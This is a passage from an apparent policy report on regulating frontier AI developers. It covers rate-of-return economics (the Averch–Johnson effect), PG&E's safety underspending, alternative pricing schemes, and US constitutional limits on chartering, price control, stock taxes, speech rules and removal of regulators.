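Regulators usually recalculate prices only every few years, in a proceeding called a rate case. Until the next one, a company that spends less than the regulator expected keeps the difference.

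### The Averch–Johnson effect

The best-known criticism of the formula is that it makes companies use too much capital. In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), Averch and Johnson derived this result for a monopoly and applied it to the telephone and telegraph industry.

Leave out depreciation and taxes. The monopoly uses capital *K* and labour *L*, which together bring in revenue *R*. It pays a wage *w*, and its cost of capital is *r*, the return that investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. Its profit, after paying for both, is

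*π* = *R* − *wL* − *rK*

The regulator limits what the company can earn on its capital after paying wages:

*R* − *wL* ≤ *sK*

Assume that *s* is higher than *r* but lower than what the monopoly would earn without regulation. The company then earns as much as the limit allows, so *R* − *wL* = *sK*, and its profit is

*π* = (*s* − *r*)*K*

Profit now depends only on how much capital the company has. To see how this changes its choices, maximise profit subject to the limit:

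ℒ = *R* − *wL* − *rK* − *λ*(*R* − *wL* − *sK*)

Here *λ* is the extra profit the company would make if the regulator relaxed the limit by one dollar, and it lies between 0 and 1. Write *R*_L and *R*_K for the revenue from one more unit of labour or capital. Setting the derivative for labour to zero gives *R*_L = *w*, so the company hires until the last worker brings in exactly one wage, as an unregulated company would. For capital, the result is

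*R*_K = *r* − *λ*(*s* − *r*)/(1 − *λ*)

This is less than *r*, so the company keeps buying capital even when each additional dollar of it brings in less than it costs. If *r* is 8%, *s* is 10% and *λ* is 0.5, the company acts as if capital cost only 6%.

A company produces a given output at the lowest cost when the extra output from one more unit of capital, divided by the extra output from one more unit of labour, equals *r*/*w*, the cost of capital divided by the wage. The regulated company operates where the first ratio is lower than *r*/*w*, so it uses more capital relative to labour than the lowest-cost method would.

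The effect depends on the gap between *s* and *r*. If the two were equal, the company would make the same profit whatever mix of capital and other inputs it chose, so it would have no reason to prefer capital. The effect doesn't mean that the company buys machines and leaves them idle, or that it necessarily produces more than an unregulated monopoly.

Averch and Johnson also showed that the company may expand into other regulated markets at a loss. Suppose it invests $10 billion in a second market and earns one percentage point less than its cost of capital there, losing $100 million a year. With a two-point gap between *s* and *r*, the larger rate base lets it make $200 million more a year in total, so it can raise prices in its first market to cover the loss and collect the extra profit. This expansion might drive competitors in the second market out of business even if their costs were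 lower.

The model assumes a profit-maximising monopoly and a regulator that enforces the limit continuously. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, a 1987 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, points out that the model also assumes regulators act mainly on the rate of return. The economist Paul Joskow argued in the 1970s that regulators cared more about prices, and largely left companies alone while prices were stable or falling. A company left alone in this way would have good reason to cut costs of every kind.

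Tests of the theory have had mixed results. In the mid-1970s, Léon Courville, Robert Spann and Craig Petersen each found signs of excess capital at American electricity companies, but William Boyes found none. The researchers had to estimate the cheapest mix of inputs statistically, so their results depended heavily on assumptions about technology and the cost of capital.

Meredith Fowlie found in 2010 that American power plants under rate regulation were more likely than deregulated ones to meet a pollution limit by installing expensive equipment. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, cites an estimate that breaking up and privatising Britain's state electricity generator cut costs by about 5%, partly because the new owners built less capital-intensive plants. But the state generator wasn't a private company under rate-of-return regulation, so other features of public ownership might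 explain the change. Overall, the bias towards capital seems real in some settings, but its size is hard to estimate precisely.

### A hypothetical AI developer

Suppose Congress gave one AI developer a monopoly and regulated its prices this way. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the developer has a rate base of $100 billion, all of it data centres. Its cost of capital is 8%, its allowed return is 10%, and it spends $1 billion a year on safety staff.

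| Spending | How the regulator treats it | Yearly profit above the cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion of data centres | Rate base | $2 billion |
| $1 billion a year on safety staff | Expense | None |
| $5 billion of safety evaluation facilities | Rate base | $100 million |
| $1 billion a year on safety staff, written off over five years | Rate base of about $3 billion | $60 million |

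The developer makes no profit on its safety staff, even though customers pay for all of them. The incentive is worse between rate cases, when the developer could dismiss a fifth of these staff and keep the $200 million a year it saved. Spending another $10 billion on data centres, by contrast, would add $200 million a year to its profit. If regulators also counted the cost of training a model as capital, the developer would earn more from larger training runs. Rate-of-return regulation could therefore speed up the development of dangerous capabilities, unless regulators limited how much the developer could build.

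Putting evaluation facilities in the rate base would make them as profitable, per dollar, as data centres, but it would also encourage developers to spend on hardware rather than staff. Suppose a developer could do the same safety work with 400 researchers, at $200 million a year, or with a $1 billion computing cluster that lasts five years. In its first year the cluster would cost $200 million in depreciation and $80 million in financing, 40% more than the researchers. The developer would still prefer the cluster, because it would earn $20 million on it and nothing on the researchers. This would be a bad choice if the researchers might have noticed a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

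The regulator could avoid this by treating safety salaries as an investment. If the developer added $1 billion of these salaries to its rate base each year and wrote each addition off over five years, the amount in the rate base would settle at about $3 billion. Some states let electricity companies treat spending on programmes that help customers save energy in a similar way. As with compulsory licensing, the regulator would have to decide what counts as safety work, and chips bought to test models can also be used to train them.

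### Profit rules and accidents

The best evidence on whether price regulation protects safety comes from nuclear power. After states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that charged market prices for power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

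*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares changes at reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same period. Safety improved after the sales, and the sold reactors also generated more electricity. A shorter article by Hausman, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), concludes more cautiously that safety did not decline and may have improved. The explanation is that a company selling power in a competitive market loses money whenever an incident shuts its reactor, whereas a regulated utility could often pass much of that loss on to its customers.

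This counts against the idea that a guaranteed return makes a company careful. But federal safety rules and the industry's own inspections applied to both groups. Wolak and Taylor attribute part of nuclear power's success in managing risk to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry-funded nonprofit that monitors plants closely. They also warn that the new market structure created fresh conflicts between safety and profit. Neither group of reactors had a meltdown, so the comparison covers only lesser incidents.

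An AI developer doesn't automatically stop selling when its model does something dangerous. The market would give it the same incentive as reactor owners only if an incident reduced its revenue, for example because a regulator could suspend the model or customers left.

Some evidence from airlines points the other way. Nancy Rose's study of 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986, cited earlier, found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, and the link was stronger for smaller airlines. A company short of money may put off maintenance, though bad management could also cause both the losses and the accidents. The implication for regulation is unclear, because a strict limit on profit would leave a company with less money for safety in a bad year, but rate-of-return regulation is also meant to make bad years rare.

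The San Bruno explosion shows how a company can collect money for safety and not spend it. On September 9, 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a regulated utility, exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. It killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. Investigators suspected a defective weld.

California's utility regulator hired the firm Overland Consulting to examine PG&E's spending. According to a news report reproduced by Valdez (2012), two state-ordered reports found that PG&E had diverted more than $100 million of gas safety and operations money over 15 years to other purposes, including shareholders' profits and executives' bonuses. Overland considered the low priority PG&E gave pipeline safety in the three years before the explosion to be far outside industry practice.

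A second Overland audit covered the small lines that carry gas to homes and businesses, which are separate from the pipeline that exploded. Claims Journal (2013) reports that from 1999 to 2010 PG&E failed to spend $50 million it had collected to maintain and improve these lines. According to the Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*, PG&E also collected $202 million more than its authorised profit on the distribution system between 2003 and 2010. Overland couldn't trace exactly where the money went, and blamed poor executive management.

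PG&E disputed some of the findings. *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, by Brattle, a consultancy that testified in the case, found that PG&E's gas transmission and storage business had spent at least as much as regulators authorised over 12 years. It also criticised the methods of an audit prepared for the regulator's staff. The exact shortfall is therefore uncertain. But there is little doubt about PG&E's wider safety failures. The California Senate's *Gas Safety Retrospective* (2020) recounts that a court found the company guilty of violating federal pipeline safety law and obstructing justice.

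PG&E spent $183 million less than authorised on pipe replacement between 1987 and 1999, according to International Business Times' *PG&E $183 million of unspent funds approved for pipeline fixes*. This is hard to square with the Averch–Johnson theory, which implies that PG&E should have been eager to replace old pipes because new ones go into the rate base. The delay between rate cases probably explains much of the underspending. When a regulator sets prices from a forecast, customers start paying for a planned pipe at once, and the company can keep some of that money if it postpones the work. An AI regulator that approved a safety budget and checked it three years later would give developers the same incentive to postpone safety work.

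### Other ways to set prices and pay for safety

Under a price cap, the regulator limits how fast prices may rise, usually to the rate of inflation minus a percentage *X* for expected gains in efficiency. If inflation is 3% and *X* is 2%, prices may rise by up to 1%. The company keeps whatever it saves until the regulator resets the cap, often after about five years. A revenue cap works similarly but limits the company's total revenue.

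Price caps mostly remove the incentive to overinvest in capital, because a larger rate base doesn't immediately raise the company's revenue. But they strengthen the incentive to cut every other cost, including safety spending. An AI developer that cut its safety budget by $100 million a year at the start of a five-year cap would keep $500 million. A serious accident might cost it far more, but its managers could reasonably expect to have left before one happened. A price cap would therefore need separate safety standards, with inspectors to enforce them.

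A tracked safety account addresses the problem at PG&E. The company records the money it collects for safety separately and returns whatever it doesn't spend to customers, so underspending earns it nothing. California moved some way towards this after San Bruno. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) required PG&E to report regularly on its pipeline work, and under a 2016 plan CPUC staff had to examine how the company had used safety money from its 2014 rate case. PG&E's *Gas Transmission and Storage Safety Report* for 2017 shows a budget of about $1.5 billion and spending of $1.2 billion, which the company described as in line with what regulators had approved.

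Tracking shows whether a company spent the money but not how well. A developer that would have to return unspent money in December might spend it in November on computing time it didn't need. Still, tracking is the easiest of the alternatives to adapt to AI, because auditors only have to count money, not measure safety.

Performance payments reward results instead of spending. A gas company might earn a bonus for reaching reported leaks within an hour, and pay a penalty if it was usually late. This works when the events are frequent enough to measure. Suppose an AI developer's models had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the developer could halve that risk. Over ten years, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from about 99.0% to 99.5%. A bonus for avoiding catastrophes would therefore pay a careless developer almost as often as a careful one.

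Payments for fewer reported incidents would be worse, since a developer could earn them by reporting less. Paying for things an outsider can check, such as fixing a weakness that independent testers found or disclosing a failure promptly, would make more sense. The testers would have to choose the targets, or the developer would choose easy ones.

### Whether the method suits frontier developers

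Rate-of-return regulation works best for a company with a monopoly, long-lived assets and steady profits. Frontier AI developers have none of these in late 2026.

AI developers compete for customers, partly on price. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, attributes part of OpenAI's recent growth to aggressive price cuts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. A regulator could approve a price high enough to cover a developer's costs, but it could not make customers pay that price.

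A limit on profit would have had no effect on OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when it had $10 billion of revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. If a regulator had set its prices by the rate-of-return formula, they would have had to roughly double to cover its operating costs, before any return on capital, and many of its customers would have gone to competitors.

Anthropic is closer to making a steady profit, but its results depend on which expenses are counted. It reported an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. The loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its third-quarter profit was about $2.5 billion, a 15% margin. A regulator would have to decide which figure to use, and Anthropic would have strong reason to contest the choice.

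Anthropic's rate base would be tiny compared with its sales. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) notes that the company spent only $482 million on capital investment in the first half of 2026, because it rents most of its computing power. If its rate base were $5 billion, a 10% return would allow it $500 million a year, about a fifth of its adjusted profit in a single quarter. A rate-of-return limit could therefore restrict Anthropic's profits severely and OpenAI's not at all, for reasons that have little to do with which company is safer or has more power over its customers.

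Rent is an expense, so the formula would give Anthropic a strong reason to own computers instead of renting them. The regulator's treatment of leases would also matter greatly. By June 30, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If the regulator included all of that in the rate base and allowed a return two percentage points above the cost of capital, shareholders would gain about $6.4 billion a year.

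Renting computing power also makes it harder to regulate what developers charge. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, own stakes in it and compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If regulators controlled the price of models but not of cloud computing, a cloud company could charge a developer more, and the developer could pass the cost on to its customers. AT&T's regulators faced a similar problem with equipment from Western Electric. An AI regulator would need to check the cloud companies' prices too.

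The assets also lose value quickly. Utilities often write off a power line over several decades, whereas Anthropic's new leases for dedicated computing run for five years. Suppose a developer buys $100 billion of chips and writes them off over five years, but better chips make them obsolete after three. It still has $40 billion to recover. A water company could charge that to its customers, who have no other supplier. An AI developer's customers would move to a rival with newer chips, and the loss would fall on shareholders and lenders whatever the regulator had approved. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) points out that the company's commitments are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. About 70% of the $630 billion in Anthropic's main infrastructure contracts is non-cancellable.

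Rate-of-return regulation would fit AI developers better if Congress created a monopoly, such as a single national AGI company, or if the industry shrank to one developer that customers could not easily leave. Even then, the regulator would need an account that tracks safety spending and a way to stop the rate formula from rewarding ever larger data centres.

Congress could get money spent on safety without controlling prices by reserving a share of each developer's revenue for safety research, on the model of TVA's payments to states and counties. The developer could keep the money in a tracked account and give whatever it didn't spend to an outside research fund. At 3%, Anthropic and OpenAI would together have set aside about $800 million in the third quarter of 2026. The law would have to define revenue carefully, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI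 counts only its own share of some of them.

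## Constitutional limits on chartering or regulating existing AI companies

Congress has broad power to require charters for AI companies and to control their prices. Courts are much more likely to stop it from taking half of a company's stock, dictating a model's output about politics, or protecting the companies' regulator from dismissal by the president.

### Power to charter companies and to require charters

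The Constitution does not mention corporations, but in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to create the Second Bank of the United States, whose Baltimore branch Maryland had taxed. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that Congress could carry out its powers to tax, borrow, regulate commerce and wage war by any appropriate means that the Constitution did not forbid, including creating a corporation. By the same reasoning, Congress could create a national AGI company to serve defence or interstate commerce.

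Most of the proposals would instead impose conditions on companies that a state has already incorporated. Congress would rely on the Commerce Clause, which lets it regulate trade among the states. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Court let Congress bar goods from interstate trade if their makers broke federal wage rules. Five justices said in a 2012 health insurance case that Congress could not use this power to force people into a market, but frontier AI developers already sell across the country.

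The closest precedent is the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. Under the act, a company that controlled electric or gas utilities could not do interstate business unless it registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Supreme Court upheld that requirement in 1938. In two 1946 cases, *North American Co. v. SEC* and *American Power & Light v. SEC*, the Court also let the commission break up holding companies and dissolve some of them, even though they had valid state charters.

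Replacing a state charter is riskier than adding federal conditions to it. Congress once let savings associations exchange state charters for federal ones without the state's consent. In *Hopkins Federal Savings & Loan v. Cleary* (1935), the Supreme Court held that this invaded Wisconsin's power over corporations it had created. The Court reads federal power more broadly now and might decide the case differently. But Congress can avoid the question by leaving a company's Delaware charter in place, as Senator Warren's bill would, and letting federal conditions override conflicting state law. Shareholders could not rely on the Constitution's ban on impairing contracts, because it binds only the states.

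Jayapal's plan would have Congress approve the largest companies, but under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can change a company's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. A committee or a single chamber therefore could not revoke a charter. A law closing one named company might also be an unconstitutional bill of attainder, which is a punishment imposed by a legislature without a trial. Letting a charter expire would be easier to defend, since the company would have received permission only for a fixed term.

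### Power to control prices, access and entry

In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Court upheld a cap on what Chicago's grain elevators could charge. Nine firms controlled the elevators and agreed on prices, and much of the Midwest's grain had to pass through them. The Court held that an owner who puts property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of it.

For a time the Court confined this principle to a narrow class of businesses. In the 1920s it struck down price controls on theatre ticket resellers, employment agencies and petrol. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), it stopped Oklahoma from requiring new ice companies to prove that the public needed them.

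*Nebbia v. New York* (1934) ended that approach. New York had set a minimum price of nine cents for a quart of milk, and Leo Nebbia, a grocer, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It held that price control was not limited to a closed category of businesses, and that a state could adopt any economic policy reasonably related to the public welfare.

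Congress therefore would not have to prove that AI is a natural monopoly before regulating prices or requiring equal access. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, suggests that AI may need the public-utility treatment that governments once gave even to hotels and milk. Courts would largely leave it to Congress to decide whether price control is sensible.

### The lowest return a regulator may allow

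A regulator can set prices so low that it effectively confiscates a company's property. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the Court struck down Nebraska's railroad rates and held that the railroads were entitled to a fair return on the fair value of their property. That test was partly circular, because a railroad's value depends on its potential earnings, which depend on the rates.

The Court abandoned the test in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944). The commission had valued Hope's interstate business at about $34 million, based on what the company had actually invested, and allowed a 6.5% return. Hope claimed the business was worth $66 million. The Court held that rates should be judged by their overall result rather than by the method of valuation. Investors should be able to earn about what they could in businesses of similar risk, and the company should be able to maintain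 its credit and raise capital.

*Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989) shows how much loss this standard permits. Duquesne had spent about $35 million on nuclear plants that it later cancelled. The decision to build had been reasonable, but Pennsylvania law barred the company from charging customers for plants that never served them. The Court upheld the law because the company's total return was still adequate. But it warned that a state might violate the Constitution by switching methods so that investors bore the losses on bad investments but never got the gains on good ones.

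An AI developer might therefore have to absorb the loss on chips that became obsolete early. It would have a stronger case if the regulator let customers benefit from cheap chips one year and made shareholders pay for expensive ones the next. The Constitution also does not guarantee a profit to a company losing money to competitors. In *Market Street Railway v. Railroad Commission* (1945), the Court refused to make regulators restore value that a failing San Francisco streetcar company had already lost to economic forces.

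### Licence conditions, forced separation and seizure

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Courts apply the balancing test of *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) to most regulation that only reduces a property's value, weighing how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. Owners usually lose these cases, but they usually win if the government physically takes even a small part of their property.

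Forced separation would probably survive a constitutional challenge. In *North American*, the Court rejected the company's takings claim, partly because shareholders could receive stock in the separated businesses or a fair price for it. Under Jayapal's framework, Amazon could similarly sell its AI business or give shareholders stock in it. A very short deadline would weaken the government's case by forcing Amazon to accept a poor price.

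The hardest cases concern property that a company must hand over to get permission to operate. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), pesticide makers had to give the government their test data before they could sell a product. The Court held that this was not a taking if the company knew beforehand how officials might use the data, but could be one if the government had promised to keep the data secret. Congress could probably require AI developers to share new safety methods if it told them beforehand how the government might use them. Requiring developers to share existing trade secrets without compensation would be harder to defend.

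*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limited such conditions. To keep prices up, the government had required raisin growers to surrender part of their crop, 47% in one year. It argued that growers had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court disagreed, saying that selling an ordinary product is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property. The government therefore seems to have a stronger case for imposing conditions on a developer applying to release a model that could help make a biological weapon, whose position is closer to Monsanto's, than on one selling an ordinary product such as a writing assistant.

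Congress cannot bind a later Congress to the promise in Bostrom's model not to nationalise AI companies. But in *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages when new legislation broke its contracts with savings institutions, so a contract would be worth more to investors than a policy statement. The president also could not seize a developer without authority from Congress. In 1952, the Court returned the steel mills to their owners because President Truman had seized them without that authority.

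### The 50 percent stock tax

Senator Sanders's tax raises the hardest property question among the proposals. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that seizing half of a company's stock is plainly a taking, whatever Congress calls it. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), which entitled a landlord to compensation for a small cable box on a building. He wrote before Sanders released the bill's text.

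That text gives supporters a better argument. According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, the text describes an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity" that companies would have to pay by issuing new shares, not with existing ones. *Sharing the Algorithm* (Bearer-Friend and Polcz, 2025), by the law professors who devised the idea, argues that new shares dilute the value of existing shares but do not confiscate them.

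The economic result is the same. If a company has 100 million shares and issues another 100 million to the government, someone who owned 1% now owns 0.5%. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) adds that the new shares would carry votes, so existing shareholders would lose influence as well as money. This supports Somin's view that the government would be taking control of property, not only raising revenue.

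Supporters also point to *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), which let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, treats company shares as a modern equivalent of the shells. But the Court distinguished the oyster case in *Horne*, noting that the wild oysters had belonged to the state and that the packers had not disputed its power to tax their business as a privilege. Frontier AI developers would dispute both points in their own case.

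*Sharing the Algorithm* concedes that the biggest hurdle is whether shares are fungible, or interchangeable in the way dollars are. Some courts treat a general duty to pay money as a tax and a demand for one specific asset as a taking. No court has decided which category a demand for publicly traded stock falls into. Shares in an unlisted company, such as OpenAI, would be even harder to treat as cash.

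Even if the levy is a tax, it may be a direct tax, which Congress must divide among the states by population. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that direct taxes fall on people or property, and that taxes on activities need not be divided this way. If courts treated a $7 trillion stock tax as a direct tax, Mississippi, with about 0.9% of the population, would have to supply roughly $60 billion of it, although no frontier developer is based there. Glogower (2024) calls such apportionment impracticable or impossible today and criticises the Court for making so much depend on it.

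The bill's supporters would reply that it taxes the activity of selling AI and uses equity only to measure the amount. The Court accepted a similar argument in *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), when it treated the 1909 corporation tax as a tax on doing business as a corporation, measured by income. But *Sharing the Algorithm* acknowledges in a footnote that the stock tax would probably resemble a property tax in its economic effect. The exception for income taxes offers little help, because the levy does not depend on income. *Living Constitutionalism, Originalism, and the Sixteenth Amendment* (Tobin and Tobin, 2026) points out that the Court also left open in *Moore* whether Congress may tax unrealised gains.

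The stock tax would probably fail in its present form. A tax fixed in dollars that let companies choose to pay in shares would avoid much of the takings problem, though it might still be a direct tax. Avi-Yonah prefers a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel. The government obtained that share by agreement, but imposing one without payment would invite much the same challenge as the stock tax would.

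### Speech, training and release

Congress can regulate the training of a model more easily than its output. A limit on computing power, or a rule requiring a developer to guard a model against theft, applies regardless of the model's output. Courts would probably uphold such a rule if it served an important purpose unrelated to speech and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, and upheld the law under this test on national security grounds.

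Whether the First Amendment protects publishing a model is less settled. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a mathematician challenged a rule requiring a licence to export encryption software, and a federal district court in California treated the source code as speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but later withdrew its opinion. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training but not a model's weights, which are numbers that only a computer can use. That distinction is plausible, though no higher court has adopted it.

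Courts have also begun to consider whether chatbots' answers are protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, as quoted in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by the free-speech group FIRE. FIRE supported an immediate appeal and argued that expression made with AI deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool.

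The ruling stopped short of finding that chatbots have no First Amendment protection. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* notes that the judge let the company assert its users' right to receive the output. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts the case with one in Georgia, where a state court suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech.

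The mother's lawyers argued that speech requires a person who means to communicate something. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*, they cited a case in which a court ruled that Blackie, a talking cat whose owners needed a business licence, was not a person and had no right to free speech. But people who use a chatbot have rights of their own. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* said that without some protection, officials could restrict chatbots to approved positions on political questions such as gender.

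A developer's decision about what its model should refuse to write may also be protected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court considered state laws that limited how social media companies removed or ranked posts. It sent the cases back to the lower courts but explained that choosing and arranging other people's speech can be expression, and that a state may not interfere just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. A developer's written policy on how its model answers political questions looks much like this kind of editing. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, suggested that the protection might differ if a company left the decision to an AI tool, so a refusal that nobody at the developer intended would have a weaker claim to protection.

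Mandatory approval before release could be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Courts distrust prior restraints more than penalties imposed after speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court if they wanted to ban a film. It also required a prompt judicial decision. Mark and Scher think an approval process for AI models could meet such requirements. The law would be more likely to survive a challenge if Congress listed the dangerous abilities that justify refusal, set a deadline for decisions and provided a fast appeal.

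Mark and Scher think an order forbidding researchers to publish would be much harder to defend than an approval system for finished models. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Courts could therefore uphold the approval system even if they struck down a general system for classifying AI research.

A charter does not let the government impose whatever speech rules it likes. In a 2013 case about grants to fight HIV, the Court held that the government could not make recipients adopt its view of prostitution as their own. The government could probably require a chartered developer to block instructions for biological weapons, but could probably not require it to praise the president or present official opinions as its own. Warren's limits on corporate political spending would also face a challenge under *Citizens United* (2010),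 although that decision approved of shareholders controlling a company's spending through its own procedures.

### Delegating power to an AI regulator

Congress may give an agency discretion if the law supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for lacking such a principle since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a programme that lets the FCC decide how much telephone companies must contribute to universal service. A mandate to prevent specified kinds of catastrophic harm from AI would probably meet this standard.

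The regulator would still need explicit authority for its most important powers. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political significance, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. An existing agency therefore could not safely base an AI licensing system on a general consumer protection statute. Mark and Scher also warn that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI, so Congress would have to authorise faster procedures.

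Congress could let the regulator spend its charter fees without annual approval, because the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024. But the regulator might have to seek many of its fines in court, because the Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties.

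Emergency orders have good support in precedent. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court let inspectors stop dangerous mining immediately, with a hearing soon afterwards. Jayapal's emergency shutdown could work the same way, but a permanent closure would normally require a hearing first.

### Whether the president can dismiss the regulators

For ninety years, Congress could limit the president's power to fire some regulators. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that President Roosevelt could not dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy differences. It reasoned that the commission mainly helped Congress and the courts and did not exercise executive power.

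Later decisions narrowed that exception. *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) held that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from removal without cause. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the rule to the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which controls Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It also held that the invalid protection did not automatically void the agency's past actions, so shareholders had to show that the protection had harmed them.

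President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without claiming misconduct. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercises executive power by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in federal court.

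The three dissenters thought the history was much less clear and warned of chaos as courts worked out which other officials the ruling covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions without cause. The ruling did not settle the position of lower-ranking officials appointed by agency heads, or of judges on specialised courts such as the Tax Court.

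The Federal Reserve is the main exception. The majority in *Slaughter* left it aside because it may follow in the tradition of the First and Second Banks, which the president did not fully control. On the same day, the Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook*, a case over an attempt to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that the governors' for-cause protection is constitutional. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) writes that the Court did not consider a challenge to the protection because the government had conceded that it was constitutional. The protection remains in force on either reading.

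Jayapal's charter authority would have to be under the president's control, since it would approve companies and enforce rules against them. Sanders's seven-member commission has a slightly better argument for independence, because managing shares is different from regulating companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the bill models the commission on the Federal Reserve, but copying the Federal Reserve's structure would not give an AI commission the Federal Reserve's history.

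Congress could still protect a body that only tests models, investigates accidents and publishes its findings. *Slaughter* leaves room for independent bodies without executive power, and earlier decisions treat gathering information as a way of assisting Congress. The body would probably lose that protection if its test results could by themselves block a model's release.

Congress could also require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes members of both parties. Suppose a five-member AI commission could have no more than three members from one party and needed four votes to act. The president could dismiss the two opposition members, but the remaining three could not then act. The effect on safety would depend on the commission's role, because without four votes a model that needed its approval would stay unreleased, while a model it had to vote to block could be released.

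### When a chartered company counts as government

A charter does not by itself make a company part of the government. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that the US Olympic Committee was private even though Congress had chartered it and given it control of the word "Olympic".

The First Amendment can bind a federally chartered company if the government controls its board. Amtrak, the passenger railroad, refused to display Michael Lebron's political advertisement in New York's Pennsylvania Station. Congress had specified in the law creating Amtrak that it was not a government agency. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bound Amtrak anyway, because the government had created it by special law for public purposes and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

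Comsat's three presidential directors out of fifteen would not meet that test, and neither would the three reserved seats on Jayapal's boards. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that Fannie Mae does not meet it either, because its conservatorship was supposed to be temporary. A national AGI company with a permanent majority of government directors probably would meet it. If the company's AI then refused to discuss a political view, users could challenge the refusal as government censorship, which they cannot do with a private developer.

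Government status also affects whether a company may help write rules. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), freight railroads objected that Congress had let Amtrak, a nominally private company, help set standards that affected them. The Court held that Amtrak was governmental for this purpose too, given its public funding, supervision and board. A lower court still struck down the arrangement in 2016 because Amtrak was helping to regulate companies it competed with for track. A national AGI company should therefore not help set safety rules for its rivals.

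### The strength of the main objections

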